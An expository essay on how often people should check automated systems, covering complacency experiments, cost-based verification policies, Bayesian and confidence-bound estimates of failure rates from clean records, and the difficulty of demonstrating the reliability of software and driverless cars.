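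Bandwidth is often a poor guide to that schedule. An observer can learn how quickly a voltmeter's needle moves because it has moved almost every time she looks, but she sees a rare failure too seldom to learn its rate. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could not have learned from the ordinary movement of the ship's coordinates how often an antenna cable comes loose. Even when nothing fails, changes in the environment can be hard to predict. *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation* (Jokinen et al., 2021) argues that drivers who switch between the road and another task adapt to their uncertainty and weigh the probable consequences of looking away, rather than following a fixed rule.

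The sampling theorem also assumes that looking carries no penalty. Thomas Sheridan showed in 1970 that if each observation does carry a penalty, and the supervisor can extrapolate from what she last saw, there is an optimal interval between observations. Moray adds that working out this interval and judging when it has expired also add to the operator's workload. For somebody with several things to watch, much of the penalty for looking at one display is that she cannot look at the others.

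The SEEV model, which Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed largely from studies of pilots, combines four influences on where people look: the salience of a display, the effort of attending to it, the expectancy of finding something new there, and the value of the task it serves. Salience, expectancy and value attract looks, while effort discourages them. Wickens and colleagues treat an ideal scan as one governed by expectancy and value. It seems reasonable to make some allowance for effort too, since an operator loses time when she has to turn her head or open a menu. But the original difficulty remains, because she cannot have a well-founded expectation of failures if she does not know their rate.

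### The experiments on complacency

Most of the evidence that people monitor automation too little comes from laboratory tasks that resemble a simplified cockpit. The best-known study is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people took part in two experiments using a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the multi-task version, they kept a moving target centred by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. There were four 30-minute sessions.

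For some participants, the routine's reliability was constant, and it caught either 87.5% or 56.25% of malfunctions. For the others, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes with the automation, participants with a constant routine detected 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with a variable one detected 82%. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected the failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

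Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had made people complacent. May and colleagues reported supporting evidence in the same year. They found that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but that even with unreliable automation they did worse than people who monitored by hand.

An automated routine that fails several times in half an hour is much less reliable than most automation anyone would install in an aircraft. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman therefore tested people with a failure that occurred only once per session. Many participants who had other tasks to do missed it, and they were more likely to miss it in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. This test is closer to the situation of a crew whose equipment has never failed, although it gives each participant only one chance to detect a failure.

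What the participants knew matters in all these experiments. In the 1993 study, their job included catching malfunctions that the automated routine missed, so they knew it was fallible, but not necessarily that it missed one malfunction in eight. A participant without that figure would have had to estimate it from the failures she noticed. If she noticed only a third of them and assumed there were no others, she would have estimated a miss rate of about 4% instead of 12.5%. Under the square-root formula, that underestimate would make the interval between checks about 1.7 times too long and raise the cost by about 15%. She could therefore have monitored less often than was ideal because she lacked information, even if she was careful.

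Ordinary learning might produce much of the pattern. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a connectionist computer simulation, in which networks of simple units adjust their connections with experience. The simulation reproduced the basic complacency effect, as well as the effects of varying the reliability, of task complexity, and of handing control back to the operator from time to time. So smugness may not be needed to explain the pattern. But even if the model explains how people come to monitor as they do, it doesn't show whether they monitor too little.

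### Why a missed failure proves little

Moray's main objection is that missed failures cannot show that someone was complacent. Complacency means looking less often than one should, and even someone who looks as often as she should will miss some failures. To establish complacency, an experimenter has to measure how often people look and compare this with an optimal rate. Moray set out this objection with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000 and developed it in his 2003 paper.

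A calculation with invented penalties shows how much this matters. An operator steers an aircraft while an automated routine monitors the gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occur every ten minutes. When the routine misses one, the gauge stays out of range for ten seconds and then resets. The operator can glance at the gauges only when her steering allows, so her glances come at random moments, averaging r per second. Each glance carries a penalty of 1 unit, and each malfunction she fails to see carries a penalty of 60.

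If the routine misses λ malfunctions per second, her average cost per second is

r + 60λe^(−10r)

where e^(−10r) is the chance that no glance falls within a given ten-second window. This cost is lowest when e^(−10r) = 1/(600λ). So if the routine is 87.5% reliable and misses two malfunctions every ten minutes, she should glance about every 14 seconds, and she will fail to see half of them. If it is 56.25% reliable and misses seven, she should glance about every 5 seconds, and she will fail to see only one in seven.

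Her detection rate is therefore 50% with the good routine and 86% with the poor one, even though she monitors both perfectly. She misses an average of one malfunction every ten minutes with either routine, but the good one malfunctions less often, so those misses are a larger share of the total. An experimenter who looked only at the detection rates might well conclude, wrongly, that the good routine had made her complacent.

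The percentages also depend heavily on the penalties. If the penalty for a missed malfunction were 600 units instead of 60, she should glance at the good routine's gauges about every 3 seconds and would miss only 5% of its failures. A detection rate of 33% can't be judged good or bad without specifying how serious a missed malfunction is compared with a lapse in steering.

The same reasoning explains the excellent detection among people who had no other tasks. Someone with nothing else to look at loses little by glancing at the gauges, so she should watch them all the time. An optimal operator who also has to steer and manage fuel will look less often and miss more.

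The difference between constant and variable reliability is harder to explain this way. The 33% is an average over two groups, one whose routine was always good and one whose routine was always poor. The group with the poor routine had more failures to catch, on average, than anyone else, so optimal operators who knew the failure rates would have checked their gauges most often in that group and detected the largest share of failures. But if the two groups were equal in size, the group with the poor routine could have detected at most about 66%, even if the other group detected nothing. People with the variable routine detected 82%. The participants were therefore probably not behaving like optimal monitors who knew the failure rates. Detection rates cannot show whether they monitored badly given what they did know.

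Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word "complacency". In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they write that calling behaviour complacent amounts to blaming the operator for missing signals when the fault may lie in the system's design. For instance, looking at the *Royal Majesty*'s map more often would not have made up for an autopilot that could not read the warning flag on its data. But the objection applies only to operators who look as often as they should, so it does not excuse the ship's officers, who were not cross-checking their receivers.

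### Measuring the looks themselves

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) responded to the demand for an optimal standard of monitoring in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to each way a participant might divide her attention. They could then compare people's overall strategies with the one that had the lowest penalty, instead of counting missed failures.

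In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the optimal strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. They then applied the model to data from earlier experiments. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this improvement inconsistent with the view that complacency caused the poor performance. If reliable automation made people complacent, one would expect their monitoring to get worse as the automation kept working well.

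This is a reasonable argument against one explanation, but it doesn't show that the participants monitored well. A strategy can improve for two hours and still be poor at the end. Efficiency in the model also depends on how a person divides attention across all the tasks, so someone could become more efficient overall without catching more of the automation's failures. And if the optimum is the same at every level of reliability, two groups that look at the display at different rates can't both be optimal.

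That independence from reliability is open to question, because it disappears if the cost of looking away depends on how often the automation fails. In the square-root formula and the example with the glances, an operator should look less often at a system that fails less often. An experimenter who used a fixed optimum would then judge the operator of a very reliable system too harshly for rarely looking. Moray is right to demand a normative benchmark, but meeting that demand can shift the dispute from the participants' behaviour to the cost function.

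Bahner, Hüper and Manzey replied differently in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). They studied 24 people who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. Participants could call up system readings to check a diagnosis. The experimenters had built the simulation, so they knew which readings were necessary to verify each diagnosis. They measured complacency by how much of this information a participant left unexamined before acting on the aid's advice.

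This measure avoids inferring neglect from a missed failure. A participant who accepted a diagnosis without checking anything would count as complacent even if the diagnosis was correct, while one who checked everything would not, whatever happened afterwards. Bahner and colleagues found clear evidence that participants checked the diagnoses too little by this measure. When the aid eventually gave a false diagnosis, the participants who followed it tended to be those who had checked least, but others who had also checked too little did not follow it.

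The experiment also tested a remedy. All the participants heard that the aid could make mistakes, but only half of them met some of its mistakes during training. Those who did checked significantly more of the necessary information later on, although many of them still fell short of a complete check. A warning that an aid may fail evidently affects people less than seeing it fail. (What a first failure does to people's trust is a subject of its own.)

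### Whether complete verification is optimal

Bahner and colleagues use a complete check of every diagnosis as their benchmark. This would be optimal if checking took no time or effort, or if errors were so harmful that the time and effort hardly mattered. In more ordinary cases, this benchmark can require too much checking.

In the diagnosis example, a complete check costs 1 unit and an accepted error costs 100. Suppose the check consists of five readings, each costing 0.2 units, and that a wrong diagnosis always shows up in exactly one of them. The chances that it shows up in each reading are 50%, 25%, 15%, 8% and 2%. The user takes the readings in that order and stops as soon as she finds an error.

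If the aid is wrong in 5% of cases, accepting a diagnosis unchecked loses an average of 5 units. The first reading uses 0.2 units and reduces that loss by 2.5. The next three reduce it by 1.25, 0.75 and 0.4 units, but the fifth reduces it by only 0.1, which is less than it uses. The best policy is therefore to take the first four readings and skip the fifth. On Bahner and colleagues' measure, a user who did this would be somewhat complacent, because she would skip one necessary reading every time.

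The right amount of checking varies with the failure rate, θ.

| Failure rate of the aid | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4% | Accept the diagnosis without any reading |
| Between 0.4% and about 9% | Take some of the readings, and more of them the higher the rate |
| Above about 9% | Take all five |

With these values, complete verification is the right standard only for a rather bad aid. But if an accepted error meant a loss of 10,000 units, the last reading would be worth taking at any failure rate above about 0.1%. A spacecraft's air supply may well be such a case, and an employer is entitled to ask for every diagnosis to be verified. A participant who accepts that instruction and then skips readings can fairly be criticized for not doing what she agreed to do, but this doesn't show that her reliance on the aid was irrational.

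Complete checking can also be wasteful when a person's attention is limited. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) consider an automated classifier that sorts a batch of cases into two classes and can refer some to a human operator for a fresh decision. They assume that the operator performs worse the more cases she receives. They prove that, for any given number of referrals, the best policy is to refer the cases where her review would reduce the expected loss most.

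Suppose an operator who reviews all 20 diagnoses in a batch is rushed and catches 60% of the errors, while another who reviews only the ten most doubtful catches 90% of the errors among them. If those ten contain 80% of all the errors, the second operator catches 72% of the total. She catches more errors by reviewing half as many diagnoses, provided she has some way to tell which ones are doubtful.

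A benchmark of complete verification also limits what can be concluded from the training result. Nobody can score above 100%, so the benchmark can register only one of Moray's two kinds of mistake, checking too little. Participants who had met the aid's failures checked more, which counts as an improvement on this measure whatever the aid's failure rate. But if failures were much more frequent in training than in service, the same training could lead people to check more than they should. With an aid that was wrong in 0.5% of cases, the user in the example should take only the first reading, for an average loss of 0.45 units including the errors she misses. If training led her to take all five, she would lose about 1 unit, twice what she would lose by accepting every diagnosis unchecked.

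## Estimating a failure rate from a record of use

To choose the best policy in the diagnosis example, the user needs the aid's failure rate. If nobody can tell her what it is, she can try to estimate it from the diagnoses she has already checked. Diagnoses she accepted without checking don't count, because she never learned whether they were right. Suppose she has checked 50 and found no errors. Her observed failure rate is 0 out of 50, but this doesn't show that the aid never fails, because an aid that was wrong in 2% of cases would get through 50 checks without an error more than a third of the time.

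### What 50 clean checks rule out

She can instead ask which failure rates would make her record surprising. If errors are independent and the failure rate, θ, is the same in every case, the probability of 50 correct diagnoses in a row is (1 − θ)^50. This is about 61% if θ is 1%, 8% if it is 5%, and 0.5% if it is 10%. It falls to 5% when

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

Statisticians call this figure the 95% *upper confidence bound*. The 95% means that if many users calculated bounds this way, at least 95% of them would get a bound no lower than the true rate. This doesn't imply that there is a 95% chance that this aid is wrong in fewer than 5.8% of cases, because that chance also depends on what the user had reason to think about the aid before she checked it.

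Some surgeons in the 1990s claimed that their operations had no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a simple formula for such records. If no events occur in n cases, and n is above 30, the 95% upper confidence bound on the event rate is about 3/n, or 6% for 50 cases. This *rule of three* works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

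Engineers who test equipment often ask the reverse question of how many trials it takes to demonstrate a given reliability. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes this as a key question for researchers. To bring the bound below 1%, the user would need 299 checks without an error, or 473 checks in all if she found one error.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but people have also wrongly used it to set an upper limit on the number of errors in the next batch of cases. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, find that three errors is too low a limit for a new batch of the same size, because it gives a confidence of only 87.5% to 93.75%. They suggest using four instead.

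The bound also depends on how well the user checks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for a treatment's adverse effects when they report finding none. If the user notices only half of the aid's errors, 50 checks that turn up no errors give a bound of 11.6% instead of 5.8%.

### From a prior to a posterior

To compare accepting a diagnosis with checking it, the user needs the probability that the next diagnosis will be wrong, which the bound doesn't give her. She can calculate it with Bayesian methods, which assign a probability to each possible failure rate. Her probabilities before she considers the evidence are the *prior*, and those afterwards are the *posterior*.

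The method is easiest to follow with only two possibilities. Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, translated 1902), imagined an urn with two balls, either both white or one white and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and gets white both times. The chance of this is 1 if both balls are white and 1/4 if the urn is mixed. If the two kinds of urn were equally likely beforehand, the all-white urn is now four times as likely as the mixed one, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. The next ball will be black only if the urn is mixed and the black ball is drawn, so the probability is 20% × 1/2, or 10%.

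A failure rate can take any value from 0 to 1, so the user needs a prior that covers the whole range. Statisticians often use a *Beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b), whose height at θ is proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). If the user finds r errors in n cases, she multiplies this curve by the probability of that record, which is proportional to θ^r(1 − θ)^(n−r). The result is another Beta distribution, Beta(a + r, b + n − r), with a mean of

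(a + r)/(a + b + n)

This *posterior mean* is the probability that the next diagnosis will be wrong. The formula shows that a Beta(a, b) prior has the same effect as having already seen a errors in a + b cases, an interpretation that Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) give in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. (Some researchers also use the Beta distribution to model how people actually form trust.)

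Laplace treated every possible rate as equally likely, which is a *uniform* prior, Beta(1, 1). After n successes and no failures, the probability of another success is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), which statisticians now call the *rule of succession*. Laplace applied it to the sunrise, taking recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds of another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what makes the sun rise. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the uniform prior as a common approach in safety applications.

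In 1946, the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a different rule, explained in Kass and Wasserman's *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (1996). He made the height of the prior proportional to the square root of the *Fisher information*, a measure of how well data can distinguish a parameter's value from nearby values. For a failure rate θ, the Fisher information in one case is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so the *Jeffreys prior* is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). This is the Beta(½, ½) distribution, whose curve rises steeply near 0 and 1.

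### Three priors and one record

Under both the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, the probability that the aid will never fail starts at zero and stays there, however many successes a person sees. The philosopher C. D. Broad raised this problem for Laplace's rule in 1918. *Resolving the induction problem* (Lee, 2020) attributes to Jeffreys a different prior that avoids it. This prior gives a probability of one half to the system being perfect and spreads the other half uniformly over all other failure rates.

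After 50 clean checks, a user with this even-odds prior should be almost certain that the aid is perfect. A perfect aid would always produce a clean record. If the aid is imperfect, a uniform prior on its error rate makes every number of errors from 0 to 50 equally likely, so the chance of a clean record is 1 in 51. The odds that the aid is perfect therefore rise from even to 51 to 1, which leaves a 1/52 probability that it is imperfect. If it is imperfect, the probability that its next diagnosis is wrong is also 1/52, so the overall probability of an error on the next diagnosis is 1/52 × 1/52, or about 0.04%.

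(In their guide to Jeffreys's main book, *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009) describe him as setting aside probability for both extremes, always failing as well as never failing. With a quarter of the probability at each extreme, the posterior mean would be 0.07%, which makes no difference to the decision.)

| Prior | Probability beforehand that θ is below 1% | Posterior mean after 50 clean checks | Posterior mean after one error in 50 | Clean checks needed before accepting |
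|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 1.92% | 3.85% | 99 |
| Jeffreys | 6% | 0.98% | 2.94% | 50 |
| Even odds of perfection | 50.5% | 0.04% | 3.85% | 9 |

Since the threshold is 1%, a user with the uniform prior should check the next diagnosis, while users with the Jeffreys or even-odds prior should accept it. They have all seen the same 50 cases and done the arithmetic correctly. The decision is very close for the user with the Jeffreys prior, who expects to lose 0.98 units by accepting and 1 unit by checking. With one fewer clean check, she would have been exactly at the threshold.

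If one of the 50 diagnoses was wrong, all three users should check. The user with the even-odds prior changes her mind most, because a single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero, as *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) points out. This leaves only the uniform part of her prior, and her estimate of the failure rate rises about a hundredfold. If the aid made no further errors, she would need a record of 199 cases before she should accept its diagnoses again. A user with the Jeffreys prior would need 150.

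### One decision needs only the mean

These users compare only the posterior mean with the threshold, ignoring how widely they think the failure rate might vary. The mean is enough for a single decision with these losses. If the failure rate is θ, accepting a diagnosis loses 100θ units on average. Averaging this over the posterior gives 100 times the posterior mean, while checking always loses 1 unit.

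Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that the aid fails in 0.1% of cases and a 10% chance that it fails in 8%. The mean failure rate is 0.89%, so she should accept the next diagnosis, as she would if she knew the rate was 0.89%. A user with a prior can therefore always calculate a best choice without knowing the failure rate, and the remaining difficulty is to justify the prior.

The result also shows why the upper confidence bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. A user who used the bound as θ would keep checking until she had 299 clean cases, although she could stop after 99 even with the uniform prior. The loss of 100 units already reflects how bad an error is, so exaggerating its probability too would count the same harm twice. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that this pessimism compounds when someone combines several such bounds.

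A high estimate of the failure rate is not always the cautious one. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. If the true false-positive rate had been zero, as observed, she would certainly have had the disorder. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000, which puts the chance that she was ill at about 2%. Winkler and colleagues combined the record with a prior based on medical advice and got a posterior mean of 1 in 14,000, which puts the chance at about 5%. The supposedly conservative bound therefore made a serious illness look less than half as likely as the posterior mean did.

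Other decisions depend on the spread of the posterior. Suppose harm occurs only if the next two diagnoses are both wrong. If the user knew that the failure rate was 1.92%, the probability of harm would be about 0.04%. With a uniform prior and 50 clean checks, the probability is 1/52 × 2/53, or about 0.07%, because a first error would raise her estimate of the failure rate. A user who is deciding whether to gather more evidence also needs the whole distribution.

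### Where a prior can come from

Similar systems are an obvious source for the prior. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans clearer. None of its first 167 patients has a serious reaction, while the old agent causes one in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, 12 times the old agent's rate, which makes the new agent look dangerous despite its perfect record. Winkler and colleagues instead take 0.15% as the mean of their prior and assume a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. The Beta distribution that fits these judgements carries only as much weight as data from 28 patients, so the 167 good results bring the estimate down to 0.02%. If they had given the old agent's rate the weight of 5,000 patients, the estimate would barely have fallen below 0.15%.

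The weight that the user in the diagnosis example gives to earlier evidence can also decide whether she should check or accept. Suppose a test report on the aid's previous version found 4 errors in 200 cases, a rate of 2%. If she counts those cases as fully as her own, her prior is Beta(4, 196), her posterior mean after 50 clean checks is 4/250, or 1.6%, and she should check. If she thinks the new version is so different that the report is worth only ten cases, her prior is Beta(0.2, 9.8), her posterior mean is 0.3%, and she should accept. Both priors have a mean of 2%, so the decision changes only because of the weight she gives the report. She therefore needs a reason for discounting it, such as evidence that the developers have fixed the faults it found.

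Favourable reports also call for caution. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* considers the possibility that developers have already adjusted a system to pass the test. A clean result may then be weaker evidence of how the system will perform elsewhere.

Knowledge of a system's design can justify more confidence than its record alone, a point Laplace made about the sunrise. In *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, Singpurwalla and Lai (2020) discuss how many successful trials it takes to certify a system. Reports that software failure had caused two Boeing 737 Max accidents prompted the question. For software that has already been debugged, they consider it appropriate to use a prior that makes perfection quite likely, so that a few successful trials are enough.

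The estimate then depends mostly on the prior. After 50 clean checks, the probability that the next 1,000 diagnoses will all be correct is 5% with the uniform prior, 22% with the Jeffreys prior and 98% with the even-odds prior. If the debugging was poor, the 98% is unfounded, and 50 clean checks are far too few to reveal the mistake. Knowledge of the design can also justify less confidence than the record alone would. An engineer who knew that the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot could not read the receiver's warning flag would have had reason to worry despite years of good positions.

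The user may not need to describe her prior exactly. Longford (2009), in *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors*, discusses asking an expert instead whether certain borderline priors are plausible. In the diagnosis example, among priors with a = 1, the decision changes at Beta(1, 49), which has a mean of 2%. With a prior of this form, she should check the aid's answer if, before seeing the record, she expected it to be wrong in more than 2% of cases, and accept the answer if she expected fewer errors.

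### Whether a prior can be uninformative

A user who has no such information, or who doesn't want to be accused of choosing a prior to suit herself, may prefer a standard one. Statisticians often call the uniform and Jeffreys priors "noninformative" because they are meant to represent little or no information about the failure rate. When the record is large and includes many errors, the choice between them makes little difference. After 20 errors in 1,000 cases, the estimate is 2.10% with the uniform prior and 2.05% with the Jeffreys prior. But when the record is clean, the uniform prior gives an estimate about twice as high as the Jeffreys prior does, however long the record is. In the diagnosis example, the two priors lead to different decisions from the 50th clean check until the 98th, when a user with the uniform prior becomes indifferent.

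Another problem, raised by Winkler and colleagues, is that both priors give a probability of one half to failure rates above 50%. Hardly anyone would buy a diagnostic aid if she thought it as likely as not to be wrong most of the time. The uniform prior also gives only a 1% chance that the aid is good enough to accept unchecked, which is a strong assumption about the question the user is trying to answer.

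Another objection is that a prior that is uniform on one scale is not uniform on another. Suppose the aid gives a wrong diagnosis only when two independent components both fail, each with probability q, so that θ = q². A user who knows nothing about the components might reasonably use a uniform prior for q, which is equivalent to a Beta(½, 1) prior for θ. After 50 clean checks, the posterior mean of θ is 0.97%, so she should accept the aid's diagnosis without checking it. With a uniform prior for θ, she should check it. The main advantage of Jeffreys's rule is that it gives the same answer whether she applies it to q or to θ.

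This consistency doesn't show that the rule correctly describes ignorance, and Jeffreys stopped claiming that any prior was uniquely correct. As Kass and Wasserman show, in 1931 he held that a body of evidence gives a proposition exactly one probability, and that anyone who assigns another is wrong. Later he compared priors to units of measurement, which scientists could settle by international agreement. According to Robert and colleagues, he gave little justification for preferring his prior for a probability such as θ, and allowed that the uniform prior might do as well.

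Some standard priors are much more extreme. Jeffreys rejected one by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which puts so much weight near θ = 0 and θ = 1 that an unbroken run of successes leads to certainty that failure is impossible. Lee defends a method that reaches the same certainty after a single success, but he is concerned with scientific laws, which usually have a supporting theory. A user who applied this method to a diagnostic aid would stop checking it after one correct diagnosis.

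The dispute affects what it means to meet the evidential standard, on which trust should match what a person's evidence supports. On Jeffreys's early view, at most one of the three users in the example could meet that standard after 50 clean checks. If priors are partly a matter of convention or personal opinion, all three may meet it, even though one should check the next diagnosis and the others should accept it. This seems right if they really have no other information. But a user who ignores a relevant test report in order to keep her prior "uninformative" is leaving out some of her evidence, and she can't defend that by appealing to a convention. (There are also decision rules that use no single prior.)

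### Independent cases and a constant rate

All of these calculations assume that errors are independent and that the failure rate is constant. Bruno de Finetti gave a weaker condition, *exchangeability*, which Singpurwalla and Lai use to make sense of trials under "almost identical" conditions. A user regards her cases as exchangeable if she would give the same probability to any two records with the same number of errors, whatever the order. An error yesterday should then worry her no more than one a year ago. If it would worry her more, because she suspects the aid is getting worse, she can't summarise the record by its totals.

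If her cases are related, she may have much less evidence than she thinks. Suppose the 50 diagnoses come from ten patients, each diagnosed five times, and the aid always gets all five of a patient's diagnoses right or all five wrong. She then has ten independent results instead of 50, and her upper bound is 26% instead of 5.8%.

Combining different kinds of cases in one count has a similar effect. If 45 of her 50 cases were ordinary and five were unusual, the bound for the unusual cases alone is 45%. The overall count is a good guide to the next case only if that case comes from the same mixture and she can't tell which kind it is.

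Laplace observed that if someone changes the coin before every throw, past throws are no evidence about the next one. Updates rarely change an automated system that much, but after a major update, the user should treat her 50 clean checks as evidence about a similar system and give them less weight.

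## Rare failures and changing systems

The user of the diagnostic aid needs 299 checks without an error to be confident that it errs in fewer than 1% of cases. Some systems have to be so reliable that nobody could collect a long enough record. An often-quoted requirement for airliners allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

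The requirement isn't absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that it implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft also has many systems that could fail catastrophically.

### How long a test would take

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy could expect to wait more than a million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would be 114 years, and a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

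Speeding up the test helps only if the system has long idle periods in service. If a program receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing is enough. But a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs every second, which leaves little idle time to skip.

Programmers also repair software when it fails, and *reliability growth models* use the times between failures to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to a program whose probability of failure per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% as testers removed its first few bugs. According to the model, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

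Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

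### What a clean run predicts

A uniform prior gives a simple answer to the question of how long a clean run will last. Under this prior, the probability that the first m cases will all be clean is 1/(m + 1). If the first n cases were clean, the probability that the next n will be too is therefore

(1/(2n + 1)) ÷ (1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(2n + 1)

After 50 clean checks, the probability that the next 50 are also clean is 51/101, or 50.5%. After a million, the probability of another million is barely above 50%. Littlewood and Strigini derive the corresponding result for a system that runs continuously. If an observer with no prior knowledge has seen t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without a failure before the chance of another billion was even.

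A long record therefore supports much more confidence about a short future period than about a long one. After a million clean hours, the formula gives a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 for a single ten-hour flight. For an airline's fleet, the probability of at least one failure is 50% over the next million hours of flying and 91% over the next ten million.

Other priors can give better odds (about 71% with the Jeffreys prior), but a modest change to the prior can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand has to more or less believe in the million hours before testing starts.

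That belief could come from the way engineers built the system. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has always succeeded. With a uniform prior on the method's success rate, five successes out of five still leave a one-in-seven chance that the next product will fall short, and the new product may not be similar enough to the old ones. Mathematical proofs can help, but they apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini think even several kinds of evidence together would raise confidence only slightly.

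This argument concerns what people can know in advance, so it doesn't show that extremely reliable software is impossible. Trust in such software could meet the objective standard years before anyone had enough evidence to meet the evidential standard. One practical response is to design systems that don't need so much reliability from a single program. Under UK nuclear guidelines at the time, assessors could never assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate protection.

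Less demanding targets are easier to verify. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that merely following a standard may cause them to miss chances to reduce risk.

### Automated driving

Fatal crashes are rare enough per mile to raise the same problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety, using US drivers' 2013 record as a benchmark.

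| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any such event to show a rate no higher than the human one | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The figures in the last column are larger because they allow for failures during the test and require an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. All the figures use 95% confidence. Google's self-driving fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by then. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars.

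Ten years later, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It counts 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. That 95% reduction means about 3 such crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, since the 95% upper confidence bound on the expected number of crashes, given 3 observed, is about 7.8.

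Biases in the comparison are harder to rule out. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. A comparison is also biased if it counts different things on each side. National figures for 2022 show 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A driverless fleet with an average record would look much worse than average if someone compared its crashed vehicles per mile with the nation's crashes per mile.

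In an independent study with a similar result, *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, where they did the study, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, and that their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where there was too little driving to draw a conclusion.

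The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no reports of fatal crashes in their period, but at the national rate human drivers would average only about half a death in 50 million miles, so they would probably have had none either. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. At the national rate, there would be about three deaths in its 271.3 million miles, and even if Waymo had none, that distance would be just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

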